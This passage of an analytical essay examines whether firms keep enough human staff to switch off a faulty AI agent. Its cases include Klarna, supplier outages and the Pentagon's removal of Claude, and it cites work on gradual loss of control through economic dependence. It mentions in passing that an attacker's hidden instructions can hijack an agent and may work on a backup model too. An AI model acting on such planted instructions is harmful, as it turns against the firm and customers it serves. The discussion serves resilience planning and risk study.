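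To provide these people, Klarna was trying out what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", in which staff log in from home when they want to work. Two people had started. He hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and Klarna's own users, and eventually to replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna then hired through contractors. (Call centres often call their staff agents.)

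Pay started at 400 Swedish kronor (about $41), presumably an hour, and recruits could work from anywhere in Sweden (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Clare Nordstrom, a Klarna spokesperson, told CX Dive that the company wanted "highly educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs", who would also pass on what they learned about its products.

Customers could already ask for a person when Klarna launched the assistant, as ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* noted, so the promise of one in 2025 was not new. Siemiatkowski told CBS News at the time of the launch that he thought this option was important. Klarna may have made people easier to reach in 2025, but it gave no waiting times from before or after the announcement to show this.

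A Klarna spokesperson told Ivanova that the company would still not replace employees who left, that the freelance customer service staff were an exception, and that "we're very much still AI-first". In the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski said he expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year.

Most press reports took the announcement as an admission that the AI had failed. Eight days later Kantrowitz published an interview in which Siemiatkowski said that the headlines were wrong and that the agent was taking on more work. For example, it could now tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it could not do in 2024.

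Siemiatkowski had a reputation to protect, but his account fits the details of the plan better than the headlines do. Klarna meant the new recruits to replace the contractors' staff, not the AI agent. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* read the plan as a move from outsourcing to direct employment, perhaps partly to save money. His remark about cost and quality may have been as much about cheap contractors as about AI. Even if Klarna had carried out the plan in full, the number of people answering its customers might not have risen.

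### How much work the agent does now

By Klarna's measure, the agent's workload has grown since the launch. Siemiatkowski put it at about 800 full-time equivalents in May 2025 and 853 that November. The agent's share of the work was still two-thirds in May 2025, which seems to be the newest figure Klarna has given. Nordstrom described this as a share of all customer inquiries, while Kantrowitz reported it as a share of chats, which would leave out phone calls and perhaps emails.

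The agent's workload, measured in full-time equivalents, rose by 22 per cent between February 2024 and November 2025, but this does not mean that it handled a larger share of inquiries. Klarna's active users grew by 32 per cent in the last year of that period alone. Unless customers needed much less help than before, people must have been handling more inquiries too.

Klarna also does not seem to have published how it calculates the number of workers its agent is equivalent to. If 700 people had shared the first month's 2.3 million conversations, each would have handled about 156 per working day. At 11 minutes each, that is more than 28 hours of conversation, so everyone would have had to hold three or four chats at once. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski instead cited 1.3 million "errands" a month, equal to the work of about 800 people, which is only 77 a day each. Both figures could be right if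 customers often need two conversations to settle one errand. Without the method, a planner could not safely use these numbers to estimate how many people would be needed to do the agent's work.

### Why savings and costs both rose

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the agent had saved Klarna $60 million. But CX Dive pointed out that customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Klarna's (2025) accounts give slightly higher figures, $53 million and $44 million, perhaps because they include items such as share-based pay. By either measure, the cost rose by about a fifth.

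Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the earlier $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had expected to pay its suppliers and what it would now pay them. If Klarna calculated the $60 million in the same way, it compared its spending with a forecast for a growing business, not with the previous year's bill, so the bill could rise even though the saving was real. CX Dive's report does not give the period over which Klarna saved the money.

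Dividing the cost by the number of active consumers partly adjusts for this growth. The later figures below come from Klarna's (2026) second-quarter results.

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Active consumers | Cost per consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | $44 million | 86 million | 51 cents |
| Second quarter 2025 | $51 million | 111 million | 46 cents |
| Third quarter 2025 | $53 million | 114 million | 46 cents |
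| Second quarter 2026 | $58 million | 120 million | 48 cents |

The cost per consumer fell by about a tenth in the year to the third quarter of 2025, then rose a little. The rise is consistent with Klarna paying for more or better human service, but "operations" covers more than answering customers, exchange rates also affect the figures, and people were using Klarna for more of their spending, which gives them more to ask about. The accounts therefore do not show how much the change of course cost.

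### Satisfaction scores and complaints

Klarna's published results contain no sign that the agent harmed its service. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Klarna said consumer satisfaction had not dropped after the launch. In November it again described satisfaction with the agent as "on-par" with that for human agents. It also reported a net promoter score of 73. This score is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend a company minus the percentage who would not, so it reflects what people think of Klarna as a whole and not only of its customer service.

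Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave CX Dive a very different account. She said customers had complained of generic answers and the agent could not handle more complicated questions. In her view, Klarna had cut costs without considering the long-term effects of poor service, and was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Leggett also said Klarna had laid off staff with institutional knowledge. Those staff worked for contractors, not Klarna, but her point about knowledge still holds, because a contractor's employee who moves to another client takes that knowledge along.

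Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the agent in 2024, found it limited but not bad. Ivanova reports that it made nothing up, but that it recited Klarna's help pages and soon passed him on to a person. He called it "a filter to get to customer support".

The scores and the complaints could both be accurate, because the agent and the human workers were answering different questions. Suppose human workers satisfy 90 per cent of customers with easy questions and 70 per cent of those with hard ones. If an agent takes all the easy questions and satisfies 70 per cent of those customers, it will match the score of the workers, who are left with the hard questions, even though they would have satisfied 90 per cent of the agent's customers. Klarna's customers could also ask for a person, so those who stayed with the agent may have been the ones who liked it.

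Some of Klarna's later figures may not be new measurements. In May 2025 Nordstrom said response times had improved by 82 per cent since the launch and repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent. A cut from 11 minutes to two is an 82 per cent improvement, and 25 per cent is the figure from the agent's first month. The agent's performance may have hardly changed in over a year, or Klarna may have repeated its old numbers.

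Neither side seems to have published the data that would settle the matter. Klarna could publish satisfaction scores for the same type of question, or report how often the agent passes a customer to a person. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna monitored the agent's mistakes closely and wanted them to be rarer and less severe than people's, so it probably has error rates as well. Leggett did not say how many complaints there were or give evidence that customers had left. Klarna (2026) reports that its active consumers rose to 122 million in the third quarter of 2026, so a mass departure is unlikely. But most people choose a way to pay at the checkout without thinking about customer service, so the growth is weak evidence that the service was good.

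Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that customer satisfaction with the people in Klarna's pilot was "through the roof", but again gave no number. These recruits may well have been better than the contractors' staff, because Klarna had picked them for their enthusiasm and paid them well. We can infer little from such a small, hand-picked group about how well thousands would do.

### Customers as on-demand staff

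By February 2026 Klarna was recruiting its own customers. Siemiatkowski said the most passionate of them already knew its products "in and out" and could log in for a while to earn extra money, much as Uber drivers do. The agent would give everyone cheap, simple service, and human help would become a "VIP experience". He compared this to the way mass-produced furniture made people appreciate handmade pieces more. He also said Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants one, so "VIP" seems to describe the quality of the service rather than who can have it.

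Klarna presents this as a way to improve its service, not as a plan for losing the AI agent. It could still provide some human fallback capacity, since people who already answer customers have working accounts and recent practice. Siemiatkowski did not say how many people had joined.

Replacing the agent this way would take thousands of people. Its 853 full-time equivalents amount to about 34,000 hours a week, assuming a 40-hour week. If each person worked ten hours a week, Klarna would need about 3,400 people. If only half of those on its list logged in during a given week, it would need a list of about 6,800. The two people in the original pilot could have covered about one four-hundredth of the agent's work, even if they had worked full-time.

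Klarna could probably find that many applicants among its 122 million consumers, but training them would be harder. If the course takes 40 hours, someone who trains for ten hours a week needs a month to finish, and Klarna must train at least four times as many people as it would if they worked full-time. Even keen users would have to learn how to use the staff's side of the system. Because Klarna is a bank, it would also have to vet thousands of part-timers before letting them see other customers' payments.

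Klarna could afford the wages for a short time. At $41 an hour, 34,000 hours of work a week would cost about $1.4 million, before taxes and training. Six weeks would cost about $8 million, compared with Klarna's adjusted operating profit of $91 million in the second quarter of 2026. A full year would cost $73 million, which is more than Klarna says the agent has saved.

On-demand staff might not log in when Klarna needs them. They can turn down work, and many will have jobs or lectures during the day, when customers are likely to write. Klarna could offer higher pay at busy times, as Uber does. A contractor is less flexible from day to day but has to supply the staff it has promised.

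### What a full switch-off would have taken

In 2024 Klarna's contractors still had most of the people Klarna would have needed to replace the agent. The agent handled two-thirds of the chats but did the work of only 700 full-time staff, less than a quarter of the 3,000 Klarna had used before. The work left to people must have been harder or come through other channels, such as the telephone. To take back the agent's work, the remaining 2,300 people would have had to do about 30 per cent more, or the contractors would have had to add 700 people. By contrast, the imaginary firm with 10,000 contacts a day had to grow from 40 people to 200.

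The other parts of the fallback were probably in fair condition too. The contractors' staff used Klarna's systems every day, so their accounts and telephone queues were active, and there were more than three of them to train each newcomer. If they had all worked 10 per cent more hours, they could have covered about a third of the agent's work within days. The contractors might have covered the rest within weeks by moving people back from other clients, though nobody has tested this estimate.

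Klarna's position may have weakened since then. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the agent was moving into "level-two support", the harder questions that call centres give to more experienced staff. As the agent takes over those questions, people get less practice at answering them. Klarna also wants to rely less on contractors in the long run. If it ends their contracts before it has enough on-demand staff, it will lose the reserve that made the agent fairly easy to replace in 2024.

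Like Ford, Klarna added people without first removing its AI. It kept the agent on simple questions and tested a new kind of recruit on the conversations where people were most useful. It could start with just two recruits because its customer service did not depend on them.

The events of 2025 cannot show how long a full return to human staff would take. Klarna has not said how long its recruits needed to reach normal speed, and they did not have to make up for a missing agent. Klarna was still using contractors nine months after the pilot began, but that pace is a poor guide to how quickly a firm could replace a few thousand people. Klarna was in no hurry, and a firm that had just lost its agent would recruit much faster.

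Klarna could find out by switching the agent off for a week in one of its smaller markets and recording how long customers waited. It has had little reason to try. Critics say the agent gives generic answers and can't handle difficult questions, but customers who ran into these problems could ask for a person, so Klarna could leave the agent on while it improved the human service. It is still extending its use of AI. In November 2026 it announced a personal assistant that handles returns and restaurant bookings over WhatsApp and iMessage (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

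## How a missing fallback raises the harm a firm will tolerate

The faults critics found in Klarna's agent were mild. A firm whose agent pays the wrong people or leaks customers' data has a harder choice. According to the argument's fourth premise, the firm will still leave the agent on if the gap in service would be worse than the harm.

### When to switch off

A firm that wants to keep its losses down should switch off a faulty agent when

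*expected harm of running on > cost of the gap in service + cost of restoring the service*

Expected harm, the cost of the gap in service and the cost of restoring the service are all totals for the time it takes to repair the agent. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million data leak counts as $100,000. The cost of the gap is what the firm loses when work goes undone or people do it slowly and badly. Restoring the service can include reopening accounts, retraining staff and testing the repaired agent.

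In the firm with 10,000 contacts a day, the agent handles 8,000. Suppose each unanswered contact costs the firm $10 in lost sales and closed accounts, and the repair takes 20 days. Real interruptions can last that long. *The Law of Stop*, a legal study by Perez (2026), describes how Anthropic withdrew two models from all users on 12 June 2026, after a US government order, and restored one worldwide on 1 July.

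If nobody can cover for the agent, switching it off costs 8,000 × $10 = $80,000 a day, or $1.6 million over 20 days, excluding the cost of restoring the service. The firm therefore tolerates harm of up to $80,000 a day. Recruiting would not help, because the agent would be repaired and back in service long before the recruits finished training.

A second firm has the same agent but can cover 75 per cent of the gap with 120 people, each answering 50 contacts a day. Only 2,000 contacts a day go unanswered, so switching the agent off costs $400,000 over the 20 days, before staff costs, and the firm tolerates no more than $20,000 of harm a day. If a fault does $30,000 of harm a day, leaving the agent on costs $600,000 over the same period, so the second firm switches its agent off, while the first leaves its own on.

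| Harm per day | Firm with no fallback | Firm with 75% cover | Saving from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Leaves it on, loses $200,000 | Leaves it on, loses $200,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | Leaves it on, loses $600,000 | Switches off, loses $400,000 | $200,000 |
| $60,000 | Leaves it on, loses $1.2 million | Switches off, loses $400,000 | $800,000 |
| $100,000 | Switches off, loses $1.6 million | Switches off, loses $400,000 | $1.2 million |

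The fallback changes the decision only when the harm is between $20,000 and $80,000 a day. Neither firm would stop an agent for a smaller fault, and both would stop it for a larger one. The fourth premise is therefore most likely to hold for moderate faults. An agent that sent bank details to strangers would probably do more than $80,000 of harm a day, and the first firm would switch it off despite the loss.

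The cost of restoring the service matters most when a fault seems likely to be short. Suppose moving the work to people and back costs $200,000. Spread over 20 days, that cost raises the daily harm the first firm will tolerate by $10,000, to $90,000, but over two days the increase is $100,000, to $180,000. If the fault does $150,000 of harm a day and the supplier keeps promising a repair within two days, the firm may decide to wait each time. After 20 days it would have lost $3 million, while switching off at the start would have cost $1.8 million.

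A firm may not have to stop all of an agent's work. If the harm comes only from refunds, the firm can take refunds away from the agent and let it keep handling the rest. If refunds make up 800 of the 8,000 contacts, this costs $8,000 a day, which even the first firm would pay to avoid $30,000 of harm. But the firm has to know where the fault is, and an agent under an attacker's control could misbehave in any of its tasks.

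### Why firms let the fallback go

At $30,000 of harm a day, the fallback saves the second firm $200,000 per incident. If each of the 120 people costs $50,000 a year and has nothing else to do, the team costs $6 million a year. The firm would need 30 incidents a year to recover that cost, but only 18 incidents of 20 days fit in a year. On these figures, the idle team would cost more than it saves even if the agent were faulty every day.

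A fallback team saves a firm more when the agent does more harm, but never more than $1.2 million per incident, because a firm without a fallback can always limit its loss by switching the agent off. In five incidents that severe, the team would save enough to cover its cost for a year. But those incidents would add up to 100 days, and a firm whose agent failed that badly for that long each year should probably replace it.

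Competition adds to the pressure to cut standby staff. Spread over 3.65 million contacts a year, the idle team adds about $1.64 to the cost of each. A rival without one can charge less, and customers will not notice the difference until something goes wrong. Managers may not notice it either. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that managers see plausible output from AI and conclude that it has replaced their staff's abilities, so the firm keeps up its output while losing its capacity to recover. The paper is conceptual and draws mainly on software development, so it describes a mechanism but does not estimate how many firms it affects.

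A reserve of 120 people costs less if they have other useful work, because the firm then pays for them as cover only when it needs them. But it loses their usual work during the incident. If that work is worth $200 per person per day, the loss over 20 days is $480,000, which raises the harm the second firm will tolerate from $20,000 to $44,000 a day. If the agent were causing $30,000 of harm a day, this firm would now leave it on too. If most of the work can wait and the delay costs only $50 per person per day, the limit is $26,000 a day and the firm still switches the agent off. The most useful reserve is therefore people whose normal work can wait for a month.

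A firm with an idle team has already paid the team's wages, so they should affect its earlier decision to keep the team but not its decision to switch the AI agents off.

### Harm to customers and the public

The firm in these examples bears all the harm its agent does. Suppose instead that customers and the public bear three-quarters of it. A fault that does $120,000 of harm a day then costs the firm only $30,000 a day, and without a fallback the firm leaves the agent on. Over 20 days the total harm is $2.4 million, of which the firm bears $600,000. With a fallback, the firm switches the agent off at a cost of $400,000, so the fallback saves $2 million overall but saves the firm only $200,000. If there were three such incidents a year, the overall saving would just cover the $6 million cost of the idle team, but the firm would save only $600,000.

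Perez writes that whoever profits from a system's continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how unevenly the harm can fall. Frimpong recounts that many wrongly accused families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the tax authority had stopped using the algorithm. Frimpong does not attribute the system's long use to a shortage of caseworkers, so the case is evidence about who bears the harm, not about missing fallbacks.

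The gap can also harm people outside the firm. When a hospital stops an agent that schedules scans, patients wait longer, and a hospital that ignored those delays would switch the agent off too readily. Sometimes the gap is the larger danger. In one scenario Perez imagines, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Nobody would hesitate to stop the agent, but the plants take days to recover and the population has no other supply. A fallback would be valuable there even though it would not change the decision to stop the agent.

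Fines and compensation make a firm count more of the harm it does to others. The law can also require a firm to stop using a system. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them in specified circumstances, but Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of 40 laws, policies and other governance instruments. Lawmakers have paid even less attention to the downsides of stopping. A Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and Perez found only one other proposal that weighed such downsides.

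### Staying with the agent after the reasons have gone

A firm that expects its agent back in 20 days needs only temporary cover, but if it gives up the agent for good, it has to rebuild a team. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, treats rebuilding as a one-off cost that covers recruitment, training and restoring expertise. Adopting the AI has a separate one-off cost.

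Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models how such costs affect a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. Entry has a sunk cost, which the firm can't recover if it leaves and has to pay again if it returns. The firm therefore enters only when the price is well above its running costs, and once in, it stays until the price is well below them. Between those two prices it carries on with whatever it was doing before, so it may stay in the market at a price too low for it to have entered. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found that it is significant even when sunk costs are small.

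The same reasoning applies to a firm that adopted an agent because it was much cheaper than people. If the agent later becomes slightly worse value than people, the firm would not choose it again, but it keeps the agent because switching back would save too little to cover the cost of a new team. The firm is avoiding a future cost, so it is not making the mistake of persisting with something to justify money already spent.

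Uncertainty gives it a further reason to wait. Suppose a new team costs $2 million, and the faulty agent costs the firm $400,000 a month more than people would. Next month's update has an even chance of making the agent as good value as people. If it fails, the fault will last for another 23 months. The firm has three options:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the team now | $2 million |
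| Never rebuild it | $400,000 + ½ × 23 × $400,000 = $5 million |
| Wait a month, then rebuild only if the update fails | $400,000 + ½ × $2 million = $1.4 million |

Waiting is the cheapest choice, even though the agent is expected to do far more than $2 million of harm if the firm never acts. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that real firms stay in business for long periods while losing money, and argued that much of this inertia is optimal when the future is uncertain. A firm that keeps a faulty agent on may therefore be managing its own money well, even though customers are harmed.

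Waiting makes less sense as a repair becomes less likely. If the update has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected cost of waiting is $400,000 + 0.9 × $2 million = $2.2 million, and the firm should rebuild now. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, another economic analysis, similarly finds that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when bad conditions are more persistent. A firm that has seen several updates fail should be less willing to wait for the next one.

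Waiting can also make the return more expensive, because former staff settle into other jobs and those who remain forget how to do the work. If the new team would cost $3.5 million after the wait, waiting in the first example costs $2.15 million and is no longer the best choice. A firm can only allow for this increase if it knows about it, and latent skill loss is by definition unnoticed. The firm may wait because it thinks a return will cost $2 million, then find that it costs $3.5 million. By then it has more reason to stay with the agent, since *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* also finds that the range in which firms do nothing tends to widen as sunk costs grow.

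*Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* deals with investments that quickly become worthless if a firm stops using them, such as advertising and dealer networks. Firms with such investments delay leaving a market until they can no longer bear the losses, because they would have to pay for everything again if they came back. A trained team is perishable in much the same way. A firm unsure about its agent therefore has reason to be cautious about letting the team go, since it can still dismiss them later but can't cheaply get them back.

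*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) includes a result on the "irreversibility of automation": once an AI agent costs less than a person, after adjusting for risk, a firm that minimises its costs never goes back to that person. The result assumes that human costs stay fixed and that switching costs are negligible, and greater AI risk or new regulation could reverse it. Because a serious fault increases the risk, the result does not imply that firms will keep faulty agents.

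### Dependence as a route to loss of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper about AI and national security, warns of the same problem on a much larger scale. People could lose control without any AI system seizing it, through steps that each look sensible to whoever takes them. In its scenario, firms that refuse to rely on AI lose business to those that do. AI starts by writing emails and ends up running departments and supply chains too complex for people to manage, so keeping pace requires still more AI. People lose the skills to take the work back, and "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive".

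In the decision rule, the cost of stopping keeps rising while the harm stays the same. If the first firm's agent goes from handling 8,000 contacts a day to 16,000, and there is still nobody to cover for it, the firm will tolerate $160,000 of harm a day without anyone there having decided to accept more.

Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect an organisation's ability to intervene when an AI system does harm. Four concern the stop itself: locating the harmful process, observing what it does, having the authority to act, and being able to isolate the parts involved. The other two are how much depends on the system and whether there is an independent fallback. A firm could do well on the first four and still be unable to tolerate the loss of the system. The list doesn't weight the six factors, so a firm can't use it to work out how much fallback is enough.

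Whether a firm in this position has lost control is debatable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A firm that would lose $1.6 million by switching off its agent still has that ability, but a hospital director who expects patients to die if an agent stops may have it only in name. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method and treats loss of control as something that can develop by degrees. It includes cases in which the people in charge see that a shutdown is needed but are unwilling to order one because they depend on the system economically, operationally or psychologically.

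If dependence is a matter of degree, a firm can reduce it gradually. In the example, each additional 10 per cent of the gap that people can cover lowers the harm the firm will tolerate by $8,000 a day. Testing the handover can also lower the harm tolerated, without adding staff. Suppose the second firm's managers have never tried their fallback and think it is equally likely to provide the full 75 per cent cover or none. They then expect a switch-off to cost $1 million, and tolerate $50,000 of harm a day. A successful test lowers that to $20,000. If the test fails, they at least learn that the fallback needs repair.

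Stopping is possible even when the costs are enormous. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. But Californian electricity companies have cut off hundreds of thousands of customers to keep their lines from starting wildfires. They could do this partly because the cuts affected only particular areas and lasted only a few days.

This reply is convincing for a single firm willing to pay for a fallback. It is less convincing against Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect firms that spend on human capacity to be at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. A rule that made every competitor keep some human fallback would remove most of that disadvantage. Their argument also concerns a whole economy, which can't hire experienced people from elsewhere as one firm can. But it is a forecast, and they give no measurements of how quickly the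 cost of switching off is rising.

### Has a firm kept a faulty agent on for want of staff?

The best evidence for the fourth premise would be a firm that knew its agent was doing harm and wanted to stop it, but left it on because nobody else could do the work. None of the cases here fits that description. Klarna and Ford kept AI that they considered useful, AccComp's program worked well, and Hydro and the hospitals had no choice about losing their computers. It is unclear whether the public record contains such a case.

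In Perez's study of AI incidents, two language models coded reports of AI causing harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. Where a stop had been possible, the analysis had two categories for what was missing: legal authority to stop the system and technical capacity to stop it. A firm that has the authority and a working off switch but no staff to take over the work fits neither category, so these figures can't show how common such firms are.

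Cases where a firm decides to leave a harmful agent running would be hard to find even if they were common. A written record of the decision would help anyone suing the firm, so managers have good reason not to publicise it, and to outsiders the episode would look like a slow repair.

People sometimes fail to stop things even when they have a fallback. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach to a runway and fly round to try again, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases, according to research that Perez cites. Investigators who found that a firm had left a harmful agent on would still need to ask whether its managers did so because they lacked the staff to take over its work, or simply carried on, as most of these pilots do.

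## Whether the fallback has to be human

A firm that has lost its staff can still switch off a faulty agent if the work can wait or other software can do it. The argument's first two premises rule out these options, but for many tasks at least one of those premises is false.

### Five substitutes for people

The quickest substitute is often an earlier version of the same agent. If an update made the agent worse, the firm can go back to the previous version in minutes, provided it kept the old instructions and the supplier still offers the old model. But a weakness discovered today may have been in every version for the past year, and no version works while the supplier's service is down.

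Another supplier's model keeps working when the first supplier has an outage or a dispute with the firm. The firm has to adapt its instructions to the second model and test them, because wording that suits one model may not suit another. The two models may also share weaknesses. For example, an attacker's hidden instructions that worked on the first model may also work on the second.

Simple rule-based software can't be fooled in that way, because it doesn't interpret messages. For example, a shop's software could refund any item under $50 once the courier has scanned the returned parcel. But rules handle only the cases somebody foresaw, and they go out of date just as a manual does. AccComp's accountants lost their know-how even though their program followed fixed rules, so a firm that falls back on rules still needs someone who understands them.

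The firm can also leave the agent on with fewer permissions, for example by letting it draft refunds but not pay them. This limits the damage, but the agent still uses the same model from the same supplier, and somebody has to approve the drafts.

Suspending the service works whatever has gone wrong, as long as the work can wait. If staff left a task undone from Friday evening to Monday morning before the agent was introduced, the task could evidently wait more than two days. Customers who have since grown used to instant answers may be less willing to wait.

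| Fallback | Bad update | One supplier's outage | Hidden instructions | Stop to all the firm's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Another supplier's model | Yes | Yes, unless both use the same cloud | Perhaps | No |
| Rule-based software | For foreseen cases | For foreseen cases | For foreseen cases | For foreseen cases |
| Narrower agent | Partly | No | Limits the damage | No |
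| Suspension | While work can wait | While work can wait | While work can wait | While work can wait |
| People | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though fraudsters deceive people too | Yes |

### Supplier outages

On 10 June 2025 a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and the service through which firms use its models for more than ten hours. On 20 October a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, lasted about 15 hours and disrupted the AI search engine Perplexity, among many others. On 18 November a fault at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, kept many people from reaching ChatGPT or Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for about three hours. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, one of them for 19 days.

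At the firm that handles 10,000 contacts a day, a ten-hour outage would create a backlog of about 3,300, which the agent could start answering once it came back. No firm would recall 160 people to cover that gap. A firm could also have waited out the Cloudflare fault, and moved to another supplier's model when Anthropic withdrew its own. Four incidents are too few to rule out a long outage that hits several suppliers at once, but in these four, neither the long interruption nor the shared one required a human fallback for ordinary office work.

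### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The US government's break with Anthropic is unusually good evidence of how long it takes to change suppliers. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once and gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Some civilian agencies seem to have thought they had six months too. NASA promised to meet a "six-month phase out requirement", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

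Other civilian agencies needed only days to stop using Anthropic's products. The State, Treasury and health departments said they had done so by Monday 2 March (Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026)). About 100 Treasury engineers had been using the products to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved to alternatives "easily". The Office of Personnel Management, which was only trying Claude out, stopped and expected no effect on its work.

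The State Department's internal chatbot, which thousands of staff use for drafting and translation, could already run on more than one model. It moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Sonnet 4.5's, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). NASA was building two chatbots on Claude and had no obvious alternative for either.

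The Pentagon was much slower. On 6 March its chief information officer gave it 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). That was about a month late, and nobody had explained the delay, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude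 de Anthropic* (2026).

Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but disconnecting the old model from every program that uses it and getting security approval for the new one take longer. Until recently, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

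Two of the substitutes, an earlier version of Claude and the current one limited to a narrower set of tasks, were no use to the Pentagon. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's influence over how Claude behaves, and an earlier version would have resolved that objection only for a time. In September an appeals court agreed that the military could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges also accepted that the Secretary of War could make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude, which ruled out keeping it for only some tasks.

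During those seven months the Pentagon kept using a product it had declared a risk to national security, reportedly even in the war with Iran (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). The Pentagon comes closer than Klarna or Ford to being an organisation that wanted to stop an AI system but kept using it because it had no replacement. The case still doesn't fit the fourth premise, because the Pentagon feared what Anthropic might do to Claude and did not say that Claude was making harmful mistakes. The Pentagon also lacked approved software, not staff. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and the people who read its summaries were still in their jobs.

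The legal dispute is not over. On 26 March the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred the government from enforcing the president's order, though the Pentagon remained free to change suppliers (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). In August the same court set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

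### The case that human fallback is obsolete

If the Treasury can replace its coding tools in days, keeping an idle team of 120 people seems a strange way to insure against losing an agent. Telephone companies don't keep switchboard operators in reserve in case the automatic exchanges fail. No number of operators could connect today's calls by hand, and hardly anyone regrets the loss of the skill. Most abandoned skills, such as shoeing cavalry horses or setting newspapers in metal type, were never needed again on anything like the old scale.

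People may also do the work worse than a faulty agent. Suppose clerks mishandle 3 contacts in 100 and the agent normally mishandles 1. If a fault doubles the agent's error rate, it mishandles 160 of 8,000 daily contacts, while the clerks would mishandle 240. If the mistakes are equally serious, a firm that brings people back harms more customers than one that leaves the faulty agent running.

Keeping idle experts is also expensive, and their skills fade. A second model costs almost nothing until the firm uses it, doesn't get out of practice, and can take on all 8,000 contacts within minutes. At five cents a contact, testing it on a full day's work would cost $400, whereas the idle team in the earlier example cost $6 million a year. The second model's advantage may also grow. Even *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding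 which human roles a bank should preserve, assumes that automation's risk to a bank's resilience will fall each year as AI becomes more reliable.

This argument is right for most routine, high-volume work. A firm that answers questions about delivery dates should have a second model ready, and keeping 160 people in reserve for the same job would be wasteful. The switchboard comparison is weaker for work that involves judgment. When an exchange fails to connect a call, the caller knows at once. An agent can refuse valid insurance claims for months without the insurer noticing, and a second model might refuse them too.

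### What a second model may share with the first

Suppose the agent and its substitute each mishandle 2 per cent of contacts. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail on one contact in 2,500. If the substitute also makes half of the agent's mistakes, both fail on one in 100, which is 25 times as many. Some overlap is likely, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that institutions that depend on shared models or infrastructure may fail together.

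A model that both the main agent and its reserve depend on may be hard to spot. FedScoop found Anthropic's tools in about half of the AI use lists that 20 agencies published for 2025, but thought this was almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers there who used it. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to investigate possible cyberattacks, but through another company's product running on Amazon's cloud. A firm that buys its main agent from one vendor and its reserve from another could discover only when it needs the reserve that both depend on the same model.

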